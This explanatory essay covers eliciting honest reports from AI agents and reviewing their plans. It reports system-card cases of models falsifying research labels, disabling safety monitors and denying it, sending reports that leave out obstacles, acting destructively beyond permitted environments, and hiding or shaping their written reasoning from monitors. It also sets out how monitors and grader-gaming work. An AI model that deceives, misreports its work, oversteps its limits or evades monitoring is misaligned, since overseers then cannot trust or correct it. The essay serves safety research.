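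The auditors in these experiments also knew there was something to find. Suppose a reviewer uses a prewritten opening on 1,000 plans, of which 20 have a harmful consequence that the agent expects and has left out. The opening elicits the real consequence in 18 of those 20. In 294 of the other 980 (30 per cent), the agent continues the sentence with a harm that it doesn't expect. The reviewer gets 312 warnings, and fewer than 6 per cent of them are real. These numbers are invented, and researchers would have to test the method on plans that hide nothing to calculate the real ones.

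A high rate of false alarms matters less if an engineer can check each warning. If an agent's continuation names commands 212 and 540, the engineer can look at those two commands, which is far easier than searching through 600, and doesn't have to trust the method that produced the warning. When nobody can check a warning, as with the SmartVault's most complicated plans, its value depends on how reliable the method is. The value of a "nothing to report" answer depends even more on the method's reliability.

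Researchers could measure this reliability for plans as Bauer and colleagues do for single passages. They could give an agent one of two settings files, only one of which makes command 540 delete the backups, and have it process the same 600 commands and the same reassuring summary with either file. The reader would get activations from the summary alone. The summary's words would be identical in both cases, so a reader that relied on them would be right only half the time. The experimenters would have to understand the consequence to plant it, so a good result would not show whether the reader works on consequences that no person has thought of.

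## Audits of 2026 models: comparing a model's account with other evidence

Nobody plants a secret in a model that customers use, so auditors have no known answer to check the model's account of its work against. They can still compare that account with a record of the model's actions, with its activations, and with its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. AI companies publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models.

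### False labels in a research task

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, spent three days testing a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. In one test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions about its work, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

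In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the falsification depended on the prompt. The cause is still uncertain, because the explanation may have removed a motive for falsifying labels or may just have made Astra more careful.

A reviewer could not have learned any of this from a plan, because "label the data as instructed" reads the same whether the labels turn out true or false. A reviewer might have noticed the problem earlier by reading the models' written reasoning. But Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of the three days, and it could not read any of Sol's, although Sol falsified labels about 200 times as often as Astra.

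### Changes left out of a report

Two episodes come from ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol that stopped safety alerts from reaching people. The researcher in charge had told it not to post any messages, and it reported only that it had sent none. In the other, an Astra agent removed a safety monitor while moving some code, reported that the work was done, and denied removing the monitor when the user asked.

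The Sol agent's report resembles the invented summary that mentioned 400 gigabytes of freed space but not the deleted backup. A direct question about the alerts might have exposed the omission. The Astra agent's user asked the right question, but the agent gave a false answer.

The record of what the agents had changed contained the evidence against both reports. Some of that evidence existed before the agents acted, because both had considered whether the monitoring should stay on. A reviewer who saw that reasoning, or read the changed code before it went into use, could have objected, but no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent started new work without monitoring, so the behaviour recurs, but there are too few cases to show how often it happens.

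OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. It plans to compare pairs of similar tasks, rerun the agents from the same point and probe their activations. Even if a misunderstanding led to the removal, it wouldn't explain the denial. The agent may have lied, or it may have been mistaken about what a helper agent had done.

### Signs of concealment in the activations

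Some of the evidence about Anthropic's Claude models comes from their internal activations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that during such actions auditors regularly found internal representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation, even when the model's written reasoning contained no sign of them.

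This is close to the failure that ELK addresses, but a model can represent concealment without intending to conceal anything. A model represents concealment when it reads a crime novel, for example, and an agent may represent how other people would describe its action without choosing the action for that reason. Researchers could test whether the representation affects the action by altering the representation, as Marks and Tegmark did with truth directions.

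These signs appear while the model acts, so a monitoring system could in principle detect them before the action finishes. However, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it available as an agent inside the company, and according to *Section 4a* the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards.

### How often reports of ordinary work mislead

OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Researchers removed the last turn of each conversation and had each model produce a new one, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means a reasonable user wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

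| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Many of the minor flags are for overstating confidence or success, but they also cover other faults, so 13.62 per cent isn't the rate of misleading reports. Part of the decrease may also reflect faults that the monitoring model could no longer detect, because it judged misbehaviour from the written reasoning and Astra tends to write less of it.

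OpenAI also gave the models coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims to have checked something they hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that didn't work, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's system card, reports a similar improvement for Claude, with the rate of dishonest code summaries falling from 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

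Newer models don't always report more honestly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two models of November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI is investigating the causes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Someone who approves plans needs the agent's summary to include those obstacles.

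Test results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations. In Apollo's tests the figure reached 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest Claude models suspect more often than other recent ones that they are being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

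### Concealment, carelessness and error

A false report can be a lie, a careless claim or an honest mistake. Suppose an agent reports that all 40 tests passed when three failed. The table lists what auditors might find under each explanation.

| Why the report is false | Log of the agent's actions | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: it misread the results | It opened the results | May state that all tests passed | Represent the tests as passed |
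| Carelessness: it never looked | It didn't open the results | May not mention the results | May contain no view either way |
| Concealment: it read about the failures and reported success | It opened the results | May mention the failures, or nothing | Represent the failures |

The log is the most reliable evidence and is enough to prove that the report is false. Auditors can often use it to identify carelessness too, because it records whether the agent checked. But a misreading and a lie look the same in the log, since the agent opened the same file in both cases. To tell them apart, auditors need to know what the agent believed when it wrote the report.

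An agent's written reasoning can show that it lied if it wrote, for example, "three tests failed, but I'll say they passed". Reasoning that doesn't mention the failures is much less informative, because an agent that lied and one that misread the test results may both leave them out. Only the activations could then distinguish the two, and probes and activation readers also make mistakes.

By this standard, the log would show that the Astra agent's denial was false, but OpenAI hasn't established why the agent made it. Apollo's comparison rules out a slip that happens regardless of the prompt, but it doesn't identify a motive. The evidence of concealment is strongest for Mythos, where the activations suggest that the model recognised what it was doing. A separate test would still be needed to show that it misdescribed the action on purpose.

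An agent that doesn't check its work should be required to attach test results, and if an agent misreads its results, a second reader should check them. These measures may not stop an agent that knows the truth and has learned to leave it out.

### Written reasoning as a partial substitute for elicitation

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. When a task needs more computation than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a reviewer can read them too. If an agent needs several steps to work out that command 212 makes command 540 delete the backups, the conclusion will probably appear in its written reasoning even if its summary omits it. The reviewer then gets some of the information that an honest reporter would provide, without having to train such a reporter.

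However, the reviewer sees only what the model needs to write down, and the model may be able to choose how to write it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what the reasoning looks like.

OpenAI measures how informative Astra's reasoning is by having a second model, the monitor, read it and answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. Multiplying these rates would give 0.72 to a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent, and zero to one that flags everything.

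Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. At greater lengths, most of the difference disappeared. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra.

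Another series of tests gave models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), Astra followed these instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7 per cent. In one example, Astra was told not to think about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, without writing down any of the computation that produced it.

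OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a fair caveat for the evasion results, but it doesn't explain the fall in the monitor's scores, because the tests that produced those scores gave Astra no reason to hide anything.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. If that holds, the consequences that are hardest to work out are the most likely to appear in writing, where reviewers can read them. But the range of tasks that a model can do without writing anything is growing. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take a person, may have increased about tenfold with Astra. Agents may now be able to foresee, without writing anything, consequences that they had to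 work out in writing last year.

Critics expect this to continue. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that written reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. Astra uses a looped design, which can repeat internal computation before producing a word. Experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worry less about Astra itself than that other companies will extend this design until none of a model's reasoning is visible. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design didn't cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning.

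Written reasoning is also useful only while nobody rewards the model for making it look good. If developers graded reasoning as they grade answers, the model would have the same incentive to satisfy the reader as it has when it summarizes a plan. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind to Astra, so it is still looking for another cause of the increase in control.

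### What a model can put into words

If a model represents something that it doesn't write down, a further question is whether it could state it when asked. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. They used the Jacobian lens, which Donnelly and colleagues also applied to evaluation awareness. For each layer they calculated

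J = average of ∂h(final, later position) / ∂h(layer, position),

where the fraction gives the effect of a small change in one layer's activations, h, on the final layer's, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

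As a much simplified example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 1. On average, each unit of the first number adds 2 to the score for "delete" and 0.5 to the score for "safe", while each unit of the second adds 1 to "safe" and nothing to "delete". Then "delete" scores 6 and "safe" scores 2.5, so the lens would list "delete" first, even if the model were about to write that the backups are safe.

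The lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, these included "halfway" and "done". In a model trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. The evidence of concealment in Mythos has yet to be tested with this kind of intervention.

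Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can report a small set of its representations, deliberately hold them in mind and use them in flexible reasoning, while much more processing happens outside this set. When they suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the model could also still recall simple facts.

In plan review, an agent that has to combine two distant commands to foresee a deletion would probably use the reportable representations, so an honest agent could mention the deletion and a lens might reveal it in a dishonest one. But if the expectation of a deletion arises in the automatic processing, it could influence the plan without the agent being able to report it. Training the agent to be honest would not help in that case, because the agent could sincerely answer that it knows of no danger even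 though some of its computation tracks one.

A lens can't fill this gap, because it detects only what the model is disposed to say. It is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. There might be no word for it to list if a concept has no human name, such as an unknown physical effect that the SmartVault exploits. ARC's ontology mismatch remains a problem even when researchers can read everything the model is disposed to say.

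Another experiment suggests that training a model to say different things can change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the representations it had gained from this training largely reversed the improvement. Rewarding accurate accounts of plans might therefore improve the planning too, and rewarding reassuring ones might make it worse, but each effect would need to be tested separately.

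### Evidence that arrives before approval

Most of these findings came from examining an agent's work after it was done, and monitoring shortens that delay. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, passes suspicious cases to reviewing models and then alerts people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of a serious security incident from July, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their permitted environment and more than 30 hours before the most damaging step. In a September incident, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

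Such delays are short enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but a command can delete a database in seconds, so actions like that have to be checked beforehand. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model must approve certain commands before they run. Since the episode with the removed monitor, this second model has had specific instructions to block attempts to switch off monitoring. This approach works for harms that someone has already thought to list.

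A check before an action also works only if the agent waits for the result. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often asked the user for permission (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

OpenAI's replay of the Codex tasks suggests that a reviewer could also get evidence in advance by running a proposed plan in a copy of the workspace, with simulated tools, and comparing the outcome with the summary. This would expose a false claim that the tests pass, because they would fail in the copy too. It would reveal the deleted backups only if the copy reproduced the setting that command 212 changes and that setting's effect on command 540. When a language model simulates the tools' responses, the deletion would appear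 only if that model predicted it, so the reviewer would depend on a second model's knowledge of the same hidden consequence.

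## The factory nobody understands: which questions a reviewer must ask

Logs, written reasoning, activation readers and trial runs each give a reviewer part of what an honest reporter would provide. Suppose someone had built a reporter that always answered honestly. This is a large assumption, since Friedl and colleagues argue that feedback on an agent's answers can't guarantee honesty even when the feedback is perfect. But it lets us ask separately whether honest answers would make plan review safe.

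Christiano and colleagues give an example in which AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People understand the factory so poorly that they can't tell whether it will make nanodrones that try to kill everyone and rewrite the world's data centres to record the highest possible reward for the AIs. Even the optimists Christiano and colleagues had spoken to didn't imagine trusting such a factory to be benevolent without an explanation.

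An honest reporter could tell a reviewer whether the factory will make machines that kill people. But the reviewer would still depend on the reporter being able to answer the right questions, and on someone thinking to ask them.

### Questions with plain answers

Narrow elicitation covers only plain questions with a clear right answer, so it doesn't settle what a vague word means or teach people new concepts. More ambitious elicitation would do some of this. For example, it might tell people whether something they would disapprove of had influenced their decision.

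ARC illustrates the boundary with Bob, a man with tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines altered the electrical field in a neuron. Alice expects no explanation except chance, so a narrow reporter may call the answer random. Then she asks for the capital of France. A machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers such things, and it makes him say "Paris". This time Alice has an explanation in mind, that Bob knows the answer, so the reporter would be plainly wrong to agree that he learned it at school.

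ARC uses the same reasoning to test a predicted future in which people look safe. The explanation people have in mind is that the AI met everyone's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the footage could look the same if the camera were pointing at a moving picture, or if the people on screen were automata or actors trained to seem happy. The original people might even be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

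In each of these alternatives, someone has to work to make the footage look ordinary, whereas a real street looks ordinary without that effort. A moving picture, for example, could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone chose that picture. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to explain the trick. ARC would accept "it just happened by chance", because the reviewer can tell from that answer that the ordinary explanation is false. ARC's later work on mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect the same difference without a reporter.

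Asking about causes also helps when the AI and the reviewer use different concepts. An AI that models the world as constantly changing fields may not represent a chair as a single object. It should still say that this is the chair you sat on a minute ago, because for a person that fact explains why the chair looks the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, "nothing has happened to it" is false whichever concepts the AI uses. ARC's other example is a strawberry that an AI builds from scratch. The reviewer may find it hard to say whether this counts as a strawberry, but it is much clearer whether it grew on a plant. If that is unclear too, the reviewer can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

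Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such mundane facts are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can later settle the hard questions about what they want. In a future that is going well, nobody needs to argue about whether people are alive and healthy, so if the answer has become unclear, something has already gone wrong.

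This works better as a reason to reject plans than as a description of a good future. A reviewer who followed it would turn down a treatment that replaced dying brain cells with artificial ones if nobody could agree whether the patients were still the same people. ARC's proposal accepts such delays because people in the future can reconsider.

### Letting later people judge distant consequences

A reviewer can't just ask how good the factory's consequences will be, because the factory may affect people for a century and the answer may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet. The question also goes far beyond narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way around this called indirect normativity, which defines a good outcome by a procedure for reaching a judgement. Today's reviewer only has to carry out the first step of that procedure.

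1. The AI predicts the possible worlds that could follow from its available actions.
2. The reviewer asks narrow questions about the next 24 hours in each world, such as whether they ate and whether anyone hurt them.
3. The reviewer chooses the person they would most trust to take over the judging. This is usually their own self of tomorrow, in the world where that self fared best, but it can be someone else.
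4. The AI predicts whom that person would choose by the same method, then whom the next person would choose, and so on for many steps.
5. The AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each available action, and takes the one they would like most.

Suppose the reviewer's future self misses a meal if the AI leaves a door unlocked, but gets fed if the AI locks it. The reviewer prefers to delegate to the future self who ate. Someone much later in the chain of delegation, who has had decades to study the factory's effects, can judge what it is doing in 2080, so the reviewer never has to. Only the first choice is made by a person living now, so the AI has to predict all the others before it acts.

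Nobody can predict in detail what people will think decades from now, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI needs to know very little about those opinions. It can foresee that people will want to be alive and have the power to act on their decisions, so it should keep them safe and acquire resources they can use later. Christiano and colleagues hope that an aligned AI could keep up with a hostile AI of equal ability, because the hostile AI would have to reason about long-term influence in a similar way.

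Christiano and colleagues state several assumptions that the proposal depends on. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complex plans. People have to be content with AI systems that mostly wait for them to work out what is good. The AI and the people in the chain also have to reason at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in the ELK report.

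Small errors could accumulate. If each daily choice had, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of handing the decision to someone with worse judgement, and nobody later corrected the mistake, the chance of avoiding such an error would be about 69 per cent over a year and under 3 per cent over ten years. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, because everyone's choices today affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow. That is a fair comparison with ordinary life, where people do correct some of their mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the chain ends with someone wise.

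An ordinary review board could use part of the idea by approving only the factory's first stage and leaving the rest to a later board. The later board would have seen the first stage's results, whereas ARC's delegates have only predictions. But this would help only if the first stage couldn't do irreversible damage.

### The ten-second advertisement

A person who looks at their own life 24 hours from now can see whether they have eaten, but not whether someone has subtly manipulated them. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it, and five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to an observer. If the AI judges outcomes by what this person eventually concludes, it will count the paperclips as a success.

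A narrow reporter doesn't have to warn anyone about the advertisement. It can distinguish safe people from pictures of safe people, but it treats whatever people can't understand as chance, so it can't tell random events from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues say that the training methods they explored probably can't be extended to detect this kind of manipulation.

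One proposed way to avoid subtle manipulation without detecting it relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone arranges it. Suppose an advertisement persuades a person that a world full of paperclips would be good. Before watching it, the person could have seen many different advertisements and had no strong preference among them. After watching almost any of the others, they would still think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. The AI should therefore consult the person's future selves in all the futures that seemed equally acceptable beforehand, instead of only the one that happened.

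Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. The person who saw the marketer's version rates the paperclip world at +100, and the other 999 possible viewers each rate it at −10. An AI that consults only the actual viewer gets +100. An AI that averages all 1,000 ratings gets −9.89, so it would avoid the paperclip world even without knowing how the advertisement worked.

The average can also give the wrong answer. People are adapted to air of a particular composition and pressure. Suppose most other mixtures would drive them mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. Breathing normal air would then be the unusual case, and the average would mostly reflect the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for the conditions most like those in which humans have historically lived, but not for whatever happens by default, because a manipulator may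 have arranged the default.

The AI itself might also manipulate people. It could build a useless factory and persuade everyone nearby to love it, which might be easier than building a good one. ARC would therefore have people in a future without the factory judge the future with it, using the reporter to ask about that future. The AI would then gain nothing by winning over the factory's neighbours. But the judges might have different preferences from those neighbours, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge is a serious complication.

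All of this requires the AI to answer counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different. An AI that compares its own possible actions already predicts what would follow from each. It is much harder to say what people would have come to value if a marketer had chosen another advertisement, because the AI has to reason about an opponent who is also comparing options, and it may not know what those options are. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

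### Six questions about the factory

In this invented example, a review board gives the reporter six written questions about the factory, and the reporter answers all of them honestly.

| Question | Kind of elicitation it needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will the cameras and instruments on the site show what is really there? | Narrow | Yes |
| 2. Will the factory make anything meant to injure or kill people? | Narrow | No |
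| 3. Will the people who live nearby be alive and well in a year, for the ordinary reasons? | Narrow | Yes |
| 4. Will the workers handle anything that doctors know to cause cancer? | Narrow | No |
| 5. Will anything about the factory change local officials' values in ways they would reject if they understood how? | Ambitious | No reliable answer |
| 6. Will the country be better off in fifty years because of the factory? | Ambitious | No reliable answer |

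The board could replace question 5 with narrower ones, such as whether anyone will bribe or threaten the officials. These would catch crude manipulation but not something like the advertisement. For question 6, the board would need a procedure like ARC's delegation, or it could postpone part of the decision.

Now suppose the factory will buy nearly all the chlorine in the country, and a waterworks 500 kilometres away will run out. The four narrow answers are still true. The reporter would have correctly answered the equally plain question "Will any waterworks run short of chlorine?", but nobody asked it. The summary that listed 400 gigabytes of free disk space as a benefit but left out the deleted backup had the same fault.

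A broader question can cover harms that nobody on the board has thought of. "Will anyone die because of the factory?" is too broad, because a large building project may well involve a fatal accident, so the honest answer could be yes for every design. "How many more people will die in the next ten years if we build it than if we don't?" would cover deaths connected to the waterworks even if nobody mentions chlorine. To answer it, the AI has to compare two of its own options, which is the easier kind of counterfactual.

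Even this question would miss a plan that leaves the factory's control system with the power to switch off the national grid, if the system won't use that power for twenty years. The board would have to ask who will be able to switch off the grid.

Other harms may involve something people have no concept for, such as an unknown process in the soil. The board can't ask about that process, and ARC accepts that a narrow reporter may describe it as chance. But the board can ask about next year's harvest. Questions about effects people care about therefore cover more harms than questions about mechanisms, although they can't cover an effect that nobody would recognise as harmful.

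### Whether people can check a powerful plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't safely approve an AI's plan for a pivotal act, by which he means an action large enough to save the world from unaligned AI. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must know something about the world that they don't, so they can't work out everything its plan will do. An AI whose plans they could fully foresee would be much weaker than they are in that field.

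Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they haven't discovered.

This is a strong argument against approving a plan by reading it. ARC starts from the same difficulty, since the SmartVault's owners can't follow its best plans either. But a medieval buyer with an honest adviser could ask whether the room would get colder and understand the answer without knowing any physics. The buyer couldn't ask whether gas leaking from the machine would damage the ozone layer.

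Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can build the honest adviser. He writes that nobody knows how to use rewards and loss functions to direct a system towards hidden facts about the world, rather than towards what its sensors and graders register. He adds that human graders make predictable errors, and that the best explanation of their grades includes those errors. Friedl and colleagues later gave a formal proof of this problem for learnable mistakes. Yudkowsky's case against checking plans therefore rests partly on ELK remaining unsolved.

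Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim about checking is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In virtually every domain of research and development, in his experience, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In the discussion that followed, he gave examples such as recognising a good computer science paper and testing a new graphics chip. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly, and people could check these one at a time.

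The two agree on many points. Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. He also thinks that probably no physical reward signal would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise. He doesn't count easy checking among his central hopes, because his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong.

Critics in the same discussion objected that errors can be subtle, and that someone who wants to deceive will choose ones that are hard to find. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone refuted it, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool them. Christiano answered that it is harder to make a chip that only seems useful than a useful one. He also thought it would be much easier to recognise an argument exposing the fake chip than to design the chip.

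His examples are most convincing when people can run tests before anything depends on the result. He says that checking a chip is easiest when you can experiment on it. The reviewers have to decide on the factory before it exists, and if it makes nanodrones, they won't get a second attempt. They could use Christiano's answer and have another AI look for the argument against the plan, but they would then have to judge that argument.

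In another exchange, Christiano described a planner and a supervisor that are outputs of one model and learn from the same data. Developers reward the planner when people, with AI help, approve of a plan's consequences, and they reward the supervisor when people judge its answers accurate. He asked why the planner's skill would extend to dangerous new plans if the supervisor's doesn't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the supervisor will lack the necessary knowledge. But the supervisor has the same role as ARC's reporter, and it could earn its rewards by simulating the people who judge it.

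### Buyers who don't know where to look

John Wentworth disagreed with Christiano for another reason in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice them when buying these things because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He and Christiano had already argued about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are an example.

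Wentworth expects that alignment research delegated to AI would likewise have important flaws that aren't obvious to the people who commissioned it. He still gives such delegation a significant chance of success, but he doesn't expect it to usually work.

A commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good ideas they hadn't noticed. With enough effort, someone could improve almost anything, and a flawed product can still be far better than what the buyer could have made. This is a reasonable defence of buying a desk, but it is less reassuring about the factory, where one unnoticed flaw could outweigh all the benefits.

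Wentworth's argument applies even if every seller is honest, which makes it the closest of these objections to the chlorine problem. Another commenter compared the situation to commissioning an app when you have only a vague idea of what you want and rely on the programmer to raise the good questions you don't know to ask. The commenter thought this wouldn't be a big issue if ELK were easy. That may be true of an ambitious reporter that reports whatever the customer would want to know without being asked, but a narrow reporter could answer the customer's questions truthfully even when they are the wrong questions.

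Christiano and colleagues mention that two powerful AI systems could help with this by debating which future person a reviewer should trust. Each system would ultimately have to support its predictions by questioning the honest reporter. For the factory, a system arguing against the plan could suggest asking about chlorine. The board wouldn't have to trust that system, because the reporter would supply the answer, and a pointless question would only waste time. Developers could reward the system for every serious harm the reporter confirmed.

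With an honest reporter, delegating the search for questions would therefore be safer than delegating the approval. The search could still fail if the opposing system overlooked the harm or had something to gain from withholding it, and no question on the sheet would reveal either failure.

### An AI that plans for the grader

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem starts earlier, when developers build an AI that aims to find plans a grader will rate highly. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about whether she would judge that he was working hard. In the second case, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. An AI that aims for high ratings likewise searches for its grader's errors, even if the grader is very capable. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train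 a grader that could withstand an AI as intelligent as the grader.

He applies this to an AI that tries to get an honest ELK reporter to report that the diamond is in the room, and to indirect normativity when the AI aims to satisfy an idealised judge. His objection therefore applies to both the board's question sheet and ARC's chain of delegates.

An honest reporter repeats the predictor's mistakes, so a wider search can get more unsafe designs approved. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 factory designs, of which 100 are safe, and the predictor mistakes 1 in 10,000 unsafe designs for safe ones. An honest reporter then approves about 101 designs, including about one unsafe design. If the planner adds a million stranger designs, all of them unsafe, and the predictor's error rate stays the same, the reporter approves about 100 more unsafe designs. About half of the approved designs are then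 unsafe.

Turner instead proposes training an AI to value the outcome itself. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he argues that values direct an agent's search and aren't what the search tries to maximise. An agent that values diamonds would therefore avoid plans likely to give it false beliefs about diamonds, because a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. He accepts that the agent could still make mistakes, but it wouldn't be searching for them.

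Other researchers replied that developers would still have to give the AI the right values. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, the AI may come to value pictures. It would then avoid being deceived about pictures, which wouldn't help the diamond's owner. The AI also decides for itself what counts as deception, so it might see a plan that its developers would call a trick as a clever idea. People would need to find out what the AI had come to value, and an honest reporter would help with that too.

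Turner's argument is strongest against an unrestricted search for any factory plan that gets good answers to the board's six questions. It is weaker when engineers ask for three designs and use the sheet to choose between them, because he doesn't object to considering a few plans and picking the best. But even then, if developers had rewarded the AI over many earlier projects whenever a board approved its plans, it might have learned to produce designs that do well on the sheet. The search for the board's blind spots would then have taken place during training.
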